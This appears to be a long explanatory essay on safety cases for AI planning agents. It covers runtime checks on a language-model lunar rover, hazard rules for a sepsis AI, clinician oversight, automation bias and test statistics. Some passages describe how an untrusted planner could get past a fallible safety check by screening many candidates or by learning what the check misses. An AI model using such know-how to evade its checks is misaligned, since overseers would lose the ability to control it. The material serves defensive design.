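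Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a wall and can change speed instantly. Let *h* be its distance from the wall minus 0.5 metres, and let α be 1 per second. At a distance of 1 metre, the robot may approach at up to 0.5 m/s. The filter reduces a proposed speed of 0.8 m/s to 0.5 m/s and leaves a proposed speed of 0.3 m/s unchanged. At 0.6 metres, the limit is 0.1 m/s.

The Robotarium, a laboratory where outside users run their own code on small robots, uses such filters to prevent collisions without inspecting the code first. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) also applies the method to car safety systems and to a robot that walks on stepping stones.

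A Simplex switch usually needs less computation than such a filter, but it confines the planner to states the backup can handle. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) enlarges this set of states by switching between several backups.

### A lunar robot with an untrusted planner

A robot can also do harm without a collision, for instance by taking an irreversible action based on false information. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) designed a check for this problem in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* and tested it on a simulated rover that repairs equipment and delivers cargo at a base near the Moon's south pole. The planner was the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

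In one mission, a power unit fails and the only spare module is faulty. The only working modules are inside units that are still running. Pulling one out permanently damages its connector, so the rover needs approval from Earth. A reply takes about five minutes, and contact will end soon, when Earth drops below the horizon.

The software lets the rover try a reversible action, such as picking up a part, unless the rover knows that one of the action's conditions is false. If the part isn't there, the rover loses only time. The rover must verify every condition before taking an irreversible action. Only two actions count as irreversible: removing a module from a running unit, and handing over cargo, which locks into place.

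The software marks each condition as true, false or undecided, and only measurements can change these entries. The inventory and the planner's statements can suggest what to try, but they can't verify a condition. If an irreversible action depends on an undecided condition, the software delays the action and looks for the quickest measurements that would show whether the condition is true or false.

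#### What the theorem guarantees

Huang and colleagues prove that no irreversible action starts while one of its conditions is false, whatever the planner proposes and however wrong the inventory is. The proof follows the entries through a mission:

1. The rover starts with a small set of facts known to be true, such as the surveyed positions of equipment.
2. Every conclusive measurement records a true value. An inconclusive one makes the entry undecided.
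3. An action changes only the conditions that engineers have listed as its effects, so the other entries stay correct.
4. Some conditions, such as the state of a circuit breaker, can change without the rover. The rover reads these again immediately before each action.
5. The entries are therefore correct when an irreversible action starts, and the software allows the action only if they show that all its conditions are true.

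The proof assumes that conclusive physical evidence is right, so the guarantee fails if a camera misreads a label. It also assumes that the lists of effects are complete and that nothing changes between the last reading and the action. But it assumes nothing about the planner, so a language model can invent facts or propose a removal too early without breaking the guarantee. Developers can measure how often a camera misreads labels, which is much easier than showing that a language model will never propose a bad plan.

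The guarantee also holds no matter how long the planner takes. The check uses the measurements and time at the moment the action would start, so it blocks an outdated plan if the conditions no longer hold. A slow planner can still fail the mission, for example by requesting approval too late for a reply to arrive.

#### What the experiments measured

Huang and colleagues ran 21,000 simplified trials with accurate measurements, using a search program in place of the language model. They corrupted plans and inventory entries, and in some trials they corrupted all of them. They also ran the language model in a detailed physics simulation. For comparison, they tested a rule that let the rover take any action unless a condition was known to be false.

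| | With the check | Comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified trials with a hazardous action | 0 of 21,000 | about 7% |
| Detailed runs | 58 | 36 |
| Irreversible actions proposed with an undecided condition | 23 | 21 |
| Number of these that the rover carried out | 0 | 21 |
| Hazardous actions in the detailed runs | 0 | 8 |
| Median time on the nine harder missions | 991 s | 801 s |

Of the 23 proposals in the first column, the language model made 19 during normal operation and the researchers inserted the other four. Under the comparison rule, six of the eight hazardous actions were deliveries onto a stand that was already occupied.

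The simplified trials satisfied the proof's assumptions, so their perfect result mainly confirms that the software works as designed. Trials with wrong measurements are more informative. The check allowed no hazardous action in 5,000 trials with error rates of up to 2%. It allowed one in 2 of 1,000 trials at an error rate of 5%, and in 4 of 1,000 at 10%. In the detailed simulation, 0.7% of measured values were wrong, well within the range where the check allowed no hazardous action. However, the errors in the trials were independent, whereas a shadow or a dirty lens could make several readings wrong at once.

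In 17 of 19 cases, verification only required the rover to read a label, which took 5.7 seconds. But in one delivery, the rover had already picked up the cargo and had to put it back to read the label, which took about eight minutes. The mission clock stopped while the language model computed, which took a median of 744 seconds per run. At that speed, real missions would take much longer than the clock recorded, and the rover could lose contact with Earth before it received approval.

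### The hazards of the AI Clinician

Sepsis treatment has no comparable theorem, but developers can still list dangerous actions, as the AI Clinician's developers did with safety engineers. The University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022) explains that the system had no fixed rules against obviously dangerous doses, and that one of the engineers identified their absence as a potential hazard.

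Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four hazards and, for each, an unsafe scenario that combines a patient's condition with a dose. The table shows how often clinicians made the unsafe decision for patients in that condition. Pressures are in millimetres of mercury. Central venous pressure, measured near the heart, roughly indicates how much fluid is in the circulation.

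| Hazard | Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | Clinicians' unsafe decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated low blood pressure | Mean blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 (53.7%) |
| Excessive blood pressure | Mean blood pressure above 95 | The highest vasopressor dose | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| Untreated lack of fluid | Mean blood pressure of 55 or less, central venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluid | 356 of 661 (53.9%) |
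| Fluid overload | Mean blood pressure of at least 75, more than 10 litres of fluid accumulated, central venous pressure of at least 15 | More than 240 ml of fluid an hour | 3,517 of 9,409 (37.4%) |

Some of these decisions were probably deliberate. Clinicians left low blood pressure untreated more often in patients who were otherwise less ill, and the data may include some patients at the end of life. Doctors may raise blood pressure on purpose after certain brain haemorrhages.

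Across 984,269 decision points, clinicians made 21,489 unsafe decisions, or 2.2%. The AI Clinician would have made 20,079. It did better than the clinicians on three of the hazards, but the difference for untreated lack of fluid was not statistically significant.

The researchers then retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points for each unsafe decision, a number they chose by trial and error. The retrained system would still have made 18,929 recommendations that the researchers had labelled unsafe, 12% fewer than the clinicians' total but only 6% fewer than the original AI Clinician's.

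A penalty only changes the score, so a high enough predicted benefit can outweigh it. If survival is worth +100 and death −100, as in the original AI Clinician, a 30-point penalty equals a change of 15 percentage points in the chance of survival. A system that overestimates the benefit of a dangerous dose by more than this may still recommend it. The original AI Clinician also gave everyone in a patient group the same recommendation, even though their blood pressures could differ.

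A runtime check based on the same four rules would have stopped all 18,929 recommendations, because each rule depends only on recorded measurements and the proposed dose. It might also have blocked some treatments that were right for unusual patients.

It's hard to know how much less effective retraining made the policy. Festor and colleagues estimated the policy's value from records at 99.5 before retraining and 90 afterwards, compared with 0 for clinicians. The first and last of these values are both implausible, because on a scale from −100 to +100 they would mean that almost every patient survived under the original AI Clinician and half died under the clinicians.

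### Missing hazards and wrong measurements

Checks can block only dangers that someone has listed. The four sepsis rules, for example, don't cover a rapid infusion of fluid in a patient with heart failure. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that checks on self-driving vehicles focus on collisions and individual manoeuvres, and may not show whether the vehicle can still complete its mission.

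The lunar rover's check had a similar gap. The rover sometimes dropped items while picking them up or putting them down, and it couldn't pick anything up from the ground. The software treated picking up and putting down as reversible, so the theorem offered no protection. Five of the 58 runs failed because an item ended up where the rover couldn't retrieve it.

A safety case should therefore claim protection only against the listed hazards, and developers should extend the list after incidents and near misses. Each new rule then applies to every later version of the planner.

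A check can also apply a correct rule to wrong information. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pedestrian missing from the software's model of a scene. A proof that the planned path is safe may hold for that model but not for the real street. In sepsis, central venous pressure is a poor measure of how much fluid a patient needs, so even an accurate reading can trigger the wrong rule.

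Developers can reduce this risk by comparing different kinds of sensor and by treating unclear evidence as undecided. Only 41% of the rover's judgements about module removals were conclusive, but none of those was wrong. Auto GCAS won't start a recovery if a system it depends on has failed, since faulty data could make it steer the aircraft into the ground. That works because a pilot is normally still flying, so a driverless robot would need another fallback.

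### Screening thousands of plans

Some checks are themselves learned models or approximations and will sometimes pass an unsafe plan. Suppose a check misses 1 in 1,000 unsafe plans, and its errors on different plans are independent. A single unsafe proposal has a 0.1% chance of passing. If the planner uses the check to screen 1,000 unsafe candidates, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

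With 5,000 candidates, it is over 99%. If unsafe plans also tend to score well, perhaps because they save time, searching more candidates makes the planner more likely to choose an unsafe plan that the check wrongly passed, just as it makes the planner more likely to choose a plan that the reward overrates.

To prevent this, developers can keep the final check outside the search. The planner submits one plan, and a rejection triggers the fallback instead of more attempts. Even with three attempts, the chance of passing an unsafe plan is at most about 0.3%. This assumes that the check catches unsafe plans the planner selects at least as often as it catches other unsafe plans, so developers should measure its error rate on selected plans. They should also avoid training the planner on the check's decisions, because the planner could learn what the check misses.

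The planner may still need a check during the search to avoid wasting time on unsuitable plans. The final check should use different software and, if possible, different sensors. If two independent checks each miss 1 in 1,000 unsafe plans, only one unsafe plan in a million passes both, and the chance that any of 1,000 unsafe candidates gets through falls to about 0.1%. Two copies of the same program would miss the same plans. *GURU* reports that shared software faults are a major concern in nuclear plants, where engineers guard against them by using different designs.

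An exact rule, such as a maximum dose, doesn't become less reliable as the number of candidates grows, provided that its inputs are correct.

### When a simpler system is enough

If engineers know the safe choices in every situation, they may not need a planner. Some insulin software, for example, calculates doses with fixed formulas. Hobbs and colleagues advise against adding a runtime check where a simple, fully testable controller would meet the requirements.

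The lunar experiments support this advice for routine work. One set of handwritten procedures completed all seven routine missions, while the language-model planner succeeded in 19 of 21 runs. On routine deliveries, the procedures took a median of 464 seconds and the planner took 1,201.

The planner handled unexpected faults and obstacles far better, succeeding in 20 of 21 runs, while the original procedures completed none of these missions. Engineers later revised the procedures for six of the seven missions, and one revised set, which took less than four hours of work, completed all six. The planner's main advantage was therefore in problems that nobody had prepared for, so a buyer would need to know how often those occur.

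A check also requires much less knowledge than a complete procedure. The braking rule does not specify where the robot should go, and the four sepsis rules exclude only extreme choices. In both cases, the planner still has many options to compare.

### When stopping is not safe

Many robots can stop safely, and industrial robots often have separate safety-rated functions for this. Other machines need a different fallback. An aeroplane can fly in a circle clear of obstacles, and a spacecraft can move to an orbit that avoids a collision.

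For a patient with sepsis, withholding treatment may be the most dangerous choice. *Artificial intelligence in health care* puts hospital mortality from septic shock, in which fluids alone can't maintain blood pressure, at over 40%. It also explains that no single blood pressure target suits every patient, so a backup controller has no agreed safe state to aim for.

Developers can choose a separate fallback for each hazard. If the planner proposes no treatment for low blood pressure, the system could alert a doctor and suggest a starting dose from an approved protocol. If the planner proposes the highest vasopressor dose for a patient with high blood pressure, the system could keep the current dose while it alerts a doctor. But keeping the current dose would fail if the patient were already receiving the highest dose. Every fallback therefore needs its own hazard analysis and a time limit.

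Even a carefully chosen medical fallback provides weaker assurance of safety than a robot's brakes. Engineers can measure a stopping distance hundreds of times under the same conditions, but no one can predict a septic patient's response to a drug with similar precision. An independent check can block a dose that doctors agree is dangerous, but it can't show that the alternative will keep the patient safe, so someone still has to examine the patient and decide what to do next.

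## Clinicians and operators as supervisors

In many medical systems, a clinician must approve every action an agent recommends. In a safety case, approval counts as evidence only if the clinician would have refused a dangerous action. A high approval rate doesn't show this, because it could mean that the agent is nearly always right or that clinicians hardly read its recommendations.

To catch an error, a supervisor needs:

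- **Time** to review the action before it has to start.
- **Independent information.** If an agent mistakes pounds for kilograms, a doctor who sees only the final insulin dose may not notice, but one who can see the patient might.
- **Skill** to recognise that the action is wrong.
- **Power** to change it. A doctor can cancel an order but can't remove a drug that is already in the patient's blood.

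If a share *e* of recommendations is unsafe and the supervisor catches a share *c* of those, the share that gets through is

$$e\,(1-c)$$

If 2% of an agent's recommendations are wrong, a supervisor who catches 80% of the errors misses 0.4% of recommendations that are wrong, and one who catches 40% misses 1.2%. On a ward with 20 sepsis patients who each get a new recommendation every four hours, the first supervisor would allow about one unsafe treatment every two days, and the second about three in the same period.

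The catch rate also depends on which errors reach the supervisor. Suppose 60 of 100 unsafe recommendations are extreme doses and 40 are subtle mistakes. If doctors catch 90% of the extreme doses and 40% of the subtle mistakes, they catch 70 in total. If a runtime check then blocks all the extreme doses, doctors will miss 24 of the remaining 40. A developer who assumed doctors still catch 70% would expect them to miss only 12.

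### The intensive-care simulation

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) measured how often doctors stop unsafe sepsis treatment. The study put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. The doctor then saw a recommendation, chose again, and said whether they would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically.

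The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, and each doctor received four safe and two unsafe ones. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply increase the vasopressor dose for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves.

Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper also reports 92% for unsafe recommendations, but this includes cases where the doctor asked for a senior opinion without stopping the treatment. That count is generous, because doctors asked for a second opinion in 40% of cases before seeing any recommendation. Each doctor had two unsafe cases. The nurse argued for the recommendation in one of them, and two junior doctors changed their minds and accepted it.

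The 29% matters because most recommendations from a good agent are safe. At a 2% error rate, doctors who behaved this way would stop about 17 of the 20 unsafe recommendations in every 1,000, along with 284 safe ones. If more than about 6% of the treatments they substituted for those 284 safe ones were dangerous, their review would do more harm than good.

The catch rate on a real ward could well be lower. The unsafe doses in the study were extreme, a third of the recommendations were unsafe, and the doctors had no time pressure. They also knew that nobody had tested the system prospectively. But doctors on a ward can watch how a patient responds and talk to colleagues.

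#### Whether explanations helped

The screen showed four explanations with each recommendation: how its score compared with the alternatives, the predicted effect on mortality, the most important measurements, and the most influential training cases. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed where 19 of the doctors looked. The other 19 had no usable eye-tracking data.

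Doctors looked at the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe cases and 704 times in safe ones. Nearly all the additional looks were at the recommendation itself. Doctors looked at each explanation an average of 94 times in unsafe cases and 75 times in safe ones, a difference that was not statistically significant in such a small group. They also did not look back at the chart or monitor more often after unsafe advice.

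The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings for each type did not correlate with how much they looked at it. Every doctor saw all four explanations, so the experiment can't show how they would have done without them. A developer would need to compare doctors' performance with and without explanations before listing explanations as a safeguard.

### Automation bias

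Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook information that contradicts it. Researchers usually measure it by knowingly giving people wrong advice.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in which 44 physicians could consult ChatGPT's diagnoses, and half the physicians received planted errors in three of six cases. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with help from a simulated AI system.

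| Participants | Compared with | Score in the comparison | Score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians treating respiratory failure | No AI | 62% | 50% |
| Physicians with AI training | Error-free advice | 84.9% | 73.3% (errors in half the cases) |
| Inexperienced radiologists | Correct advice | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | Correct advice | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Only the first row compares wrong advice with no advice. The differences in the other rows also include the benefit of good advice, so they overstate the harm of wrong advice. Still, experience reduced the problem without removing it. The physicians in the second row had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could ignore ChatGPT, but about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

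A system that withholds predictions likely to be wrong can create a new hazard by handing the decision back to the clinician. Jabbour and colleagues tested this remedy with software that hid every wrong prediction and told the clinician to decide alone. The software used the known diagnoses to decide what to hide, which no real product could do. Even so, accuracy recovered only partly, and clinicians left more patients without a treatment they needed than when they worked without AI.

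Warnings may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians reviewed advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained planted errors in half the cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating that three other language models gave each recommendation. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Safety then depends partly on the rating models, which can also make mistakes.

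Time pressure can make errors larger without making them more frequent. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested experts who estimated what share of the cells in a tissue sample came from a tumour. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in about 7% of assessments, with or without time pressure, but the experts' estimates were further from the truth when they had to hurry.

A supervisor who follows wrong advice may also fail to learn from the results. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly labelled some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most physicians gave those patients more doses and then judged the drug more effective for them.

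### When people and AI do better together

Studies that reveal automation bias often give people far more wrong advice than a good product would. When the advice is mostly right, people can correct many more errors than they introduce. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images before and after seeing an AI diagnosis. With the AI's diagnosis, they corrected 384 errors and introduced 46. In the pathology experiment, by contrast, experts switched to the AI's side of a treatment threshold correctly 29 times and wrongly 38 times.

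*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an assistant that listened to 13 physicians as they questioned simulated patients. The physicians included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Consultations with the assistant took 10.7% longer. When the assistant was wrong, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see its suggestion and 38.8% if they couldn't, though this difference could be due to chance. Physicians without the assistant had no access to other references, and one of the researchers works for the company that makes it.

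There is less evidence from real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between notes written by doctors who received a chatbot's report on the patient and notes written by doctors who didn't. This suggests that doctors weren't simply copying the report, but the comparison didn't measure how many of the chatbot's errors they caught.

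### Loss of skill

A doctor who relies on an agent for months may become worse at spotting its mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a study of Polish doctors who used AI to find bowel growths during colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies, but afterwards the rate fell to 22.4% in colonoscopies done without it. Because this was not a randomised trial, changes in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

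Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
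| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that AI helped inexperienced doctors while they used it. Neither the inexperienced nor the experienced doctors had clearly gained or lost skill afterwards. However, the interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Spotting a growth on a screen is also a different skill from planning treatment, so neither study shows whether doctors who use a planning agent will lose the ability to supervise it.

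### Why plans are harder to review

A radiologist can compare a single prediction with the image, but errors in a treatment plan are harder to find because they can occur at any step. If each of ten steps has a 1% chance of being wrong, nearly 10% of plans will contain at least one error.

Later steps also depend on how the patient responds, so the doctor, like the planner, faces more possible futures with each step. If a patient can respond to each treatment in three ways, there are 3⁵ = 243 ways to reach the sixth decision, too many for a doctor to review in advance. A hospital could ask a doctor to approve only the next step, but then a doctor would have to return before each one.

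A planner may compare several treatments and show the doctor only one. The doctor then can't tell whether a safer option scored almost as well, or whether the planner considered one at all. An explanation may not help, because it doesn't necessarily describe how the planner chose the treatment. R-LLMC, for example, generates its rationale after it has selected a treatment.

People tend to check less when checking is difficult. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that users defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to verify, and that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's errors when doing so took extra effort. A supervisor may be able to approve a plan with one click but could need several minutes to rewrite it.

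*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested having physicians review complete plans. The system, g-AMIE, interviewed actors who played patients, then drafted a diagnosis and a plan. An experienced physician could edit the draft before approving it. Reviewing the draft took about 40% less of the physician's time than conducting a full consultation by text had taken in an earlier study.

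When g-AMIE wrote the drafts, independent physicians rated the overall result highly in 68.3% of the 60 scenarios, compared with 35.0% when early-career physicians wrote them under the same rules and 43.3% when nurse practitioners and physician assistants did. The reviewers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 scenarios and made them worse in 13, so most of the quality came from the draft.

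g-AMIE's plans had more room for improvement than its diagnoses. The correct condition was somewhere on its list in 91.7% of scenarios, but its plans covered only 38.5% of the expected next steps on average. A missing step is easy to overlook because nothing on the page is wrong. In one example, the draft didn't mention that the patient might need to go to hospital.

### Taking over a moving machine

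Drivers and robot operators have much less time to intervene than most doctors. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviewed experiments that measured how long drivers take to resume control from an automated car. The average across studies was 2.72 seconds, but study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79. Drivers usually reacted faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they were busy with something else.

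At 100 kilometres per hour, a car travels 76 metres in 2.72 seconds and 550 metres in 19.79 seconds. Even a warehouse robot moving at 1 metre per second would travel 2.7 metres in the average takeover time, but the automatic brakes in the earlier example stop it within 0.8 metres. A safety driver can still prevent accidents by watching the road and acting before the car issues a takeover request, but a safety case would need evidence that the driver stays alert through hours without incident.

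A remote operator has even more to do. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes a process in which the vehicle alerts the operator and starts a manoeuvre to reduce the risk. The operator connects, assesses the situation, and takes over once the vehicle is in a safe state, typically at a standstill. The operator can then drive the vehicle or help it choose a route. The vehicle therefore has to avoid a collision by itself, and the operator gets it moving again afterwards.

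### Should a clinician always have to approve?

*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) reports the World Health Organization's position that "the final decision should remain with humans" and notes that the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of diagnostic systems it classes as high-risk. One good reason for human oversight is that a doctor may know things the record leaves out, such as how ill a patient looks or which risks the patient is willing to accept. Another is that doctors can stop most extreme doses when they have time to examine the patient, as the intensive-care simulation shows.

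The argument against compulsory approval is that it can become a formality. At seven minutes each, roughly the time the simulation allowed, a doctor with 120 recommendations to review in a day would need 14 hours. If the doctor approves them in seconds instead, patients wait longer for treatment and gain little protection. The doctor may also take the blame for an error they had no realistic chance of catching. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* describes responsibility for harm from AI-assisted diagnosis as legally unresolved.

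Both sides could accept that human approval is worthwhile where it catches enough errors to justify the delay and the good recommendations it blocks. Whether it does differs between products and will change as agents improve. If an agent becomes more accurate than its supervisors, more of the changes they make to its recommendations will be mistakes. A safety case should give no credit for human approval until the developer has measured what share of the agent's errors supervisors catch.

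### Testing the supervisors

The most direct way to test supervisors is to plant known errors in realistic work and count how many they catch. The staff, screens, workload and interruptions should match normal use. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias in studies where experts did a task from their own job, so results from students or paid online participants may not apply to clinicians and operators.

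The planted errors should include wrong input data, missing steps and subtle mistakes that the planner has made in simulation, as well as extreme doses. In a live hospital, the software must stop every planted action from reaching a patient, even if a doctor approves it. Staff should know that these tests happen, but not when.

Suppose a developer wants to show that doctors catch more than 80% of errors. Catching 45 of 50 planted errors would support the claim, because doctors with a true catch rate of 80% would catch at least that many only 4.8% of the time. Catching 44 would not be enough. This calculation treats the 50 results as independent, so the errors should be spread across many doctors.

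Planting errors too often would make doctors unusually alert. At a realistic rate of 2%, planting 50 errors would take 2,500 recommendations, or about three weeks on the 20-patient ward. The developer should also record how long each review takes, how many safe recommendations doctors reject and what they choose instead. Comparing these results with those of the agent alone and doctors alone would show whether the review improves care.

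The hospital should repeat the test after several months, because doctors may by then trust the agent more or have lost some skill. If they catch too few errors, the developer could improve the review or limit the agent to safer decisions. Removing the approval step would be a larger change, because regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguish between supervised and autonomous action.

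## Simulation, trials and how much testing is enough

Developers usually test a planning agent in stages, starting where a mistake can't hurt anyone. They run it in a simulator, then on records of past cases, then on live cases without acting on its output. If the results are good, clinicians or operators use it under supervision, and a randomised trial compares it with ordinary practice.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it cannot show | Who bears the risk |
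|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Failures over long series of actions, including dangerous ones | Effects that the simulator leaves out | Nobody |
| Replay of past cases | Errors on real, incomplete data | What would have followed a different action | Nobody, apart from the risk to patients' privacy |
| Shadow operation | Late answers, broken data feeds, disagreements with staff | How patients or surroundings respond to the agent's actions | Almost nobody, because staff work as usual |
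| Supervised use | How people use the agent, and common harms | Whether people do better with the agent than without it | Patients and bystanders, whom a supervisor may protect |
| Randomised trial | The agent's average effect on outcomes | Rare harms, and the effects of later versions | Patients in the trial |

### From simulation to supervised use

A simulator can show what would have happened after each possible action, which no real trial can. *TrialAgentBench* (Clifton, 2026) used this to test 24 language models on the work of a fictional drug company. When the task was to analyse trial records, the strongest models came within 6% of a reference analysis. Tests of single analyses would have missed how much worse the models did when they had to run a whole development programme and decide what evidence to buy and when to stop. The best model achieved 48% of the value that perfect knowledge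 would have allowed, while a simple set of rules achieved 58%.

Replay tests the agent on the missing values and contradictory notes found in real records, but recorded events don't change in response to the agent's actions. A pedestrian who stepped aside for the original robot will step aside in the replay too, even if the new planner has turned the other way. The recordings should also be newer than the agent's training data, because otherwise the agent may have learned from the same cases.

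In shadow operation, the agent receives live data but staff don't act on its output. *Evaluation of two large language models for intensive care unit discharge decisions* (Turan, Baydemir and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design to compare ChatGPT's and Gemini's judgements with doctors'. Agreement is only a rough measure of quality, since doctors can also be wrong. Shadow operation also tests a plan only one step at a time. If an agent agrees with doctors on 90% of decisions, and the disagreements are independent, only about 35% of patients with ten decisions will receive the agent's choice every time. For the others, the data after the first disagreement reflect the doctors' choices. The hospital also needs a rule for what to do if the agent spots an urgent danger that staff have missed.

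Utah is testing supervised use of a chatbot from Doctronic, a US company, that can renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, the plan is for doctors to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the chatbot recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Without the review, the chatbot would have renewed a prescription against a doctor's judgement in 6 or 7 of every 100 cases, though not all of these renewals would have caused harm.

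Supervised use can also show that staff use a tool less over time. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) tested a system called SHAKED in a hospital emergency department. The journal's summary describes safe integration but a steady decline in use over four weeks.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose an agent completes *n* independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

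$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If doctors found no dangerous renewals among Utah's first 250 patients, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%. To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. One failure raises the number of trials needed to about 47,000, and two raise it to about 63,000. A developer who fixes the fault should normally start counting again, because the fixed system is a new one.

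Fifty warehouse robots that each make 20 trips a day would complete 30,000 trips in a month. In sepsis care, the equivalent of a trip is a patient's whole treatment. Komorowski and colleagues built the AI Clinician from 17,083 admissions, fewer than the number of trips the robots would make in that month.

### Why reruns are not new cases

The calculation requires independent trials, and reruns of one case aren't independent. An agent that mistakes pounds for kilograms may do so every time it meets a patient who enters pounds, and never with anyone else. If a developer runs 100 simulated patients 300 times each, the effective number of trials is roughly

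$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k\,m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where *k* is the number of cases, *m* is the number of runs per case and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same case. With a correlation of 0.5, the 30,000 runs are worth about 199 independent trials. If all of them are clean, the upper bound is about 1.5%, not 0.01%. Reruns are still useful for measuring how much the agent's choices vary on the same case.

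Studies with many participants can have the same weakness. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* randomly assigned 92 physicians to answer five written cases with or without GPT-4. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* gave 1,298 UK participants scenarios drawn from a set of ten. More participants would show more precisely how people handle those cases, but not whether the results hold for other illnesses. Neither study could measure harm, because there were no patients.

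### Testing with the real budget and load

A test result applies to the agent as it was configured and run during the test. The small model that Barazandeh and colleagues tested missed nearly all its deadlines under heavy load, so 30,000 trials without a failure on a lightly loaded server would be poor evidence of how an agent performs on a busy one. Testing with a shorter search than the agent uses in deployment can also hide faults in how it scores plans.

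Before running the tests that count, a developer should set the model version, hardware, load, time limit and maximum number of candidates to match real use. If the planner is late and a fallback takes over, the developer should count the fallback's result.

### Checking the simulator

Simulated trials are evidence about the real world only if engineers have compared the simulator with reality. They usually start with individual parts of the simulation, for example by measuring a robot's real stopping distance on several types of floor. They then run the same scenarios in the simulator and in reality, leaving out any they used to tune the simulator.

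Suppose a simulator predicts that a robot will block a corridor on 2% of trips. If that were right, 300 real trips would produce six blockages on average, and the chance of 13 or more would be below 1%. Seeing 13 or more would therefore be good reason to distrust the simulator. Each outcome has to be compared with its prediction separately, since Iqbal's replayed missions predicted close calls better than they predicted failed route checks.

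Comparing simulated and real failure rates directly doesn't work for rare failures. If the simulator predicts one collision in 10,000 trips and the true rate is ten times higher, there is a 74% chance that 300 real trips will pass without a collision. Engineers can instead compare more frequent events that come before collisions, such as how close the robot gets to people and how late it brakes.

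Engineers also need to check the simulator on the actions the planner chooses, because a search tends to find actions that the simulator scores too highly. A robot can carry out a sample of these actions on a test track. A patient simulator such as ICU-Sepsis is harder to check, because its results for rare treatments are guesses. It can expose a bad policy, but its results are weak evidence that an unusual treatment is safe.

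### Testing rare hazards

Testers can create a rare hazard more often than it occurs in use, then correct for this with weights. The estimated failure rate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

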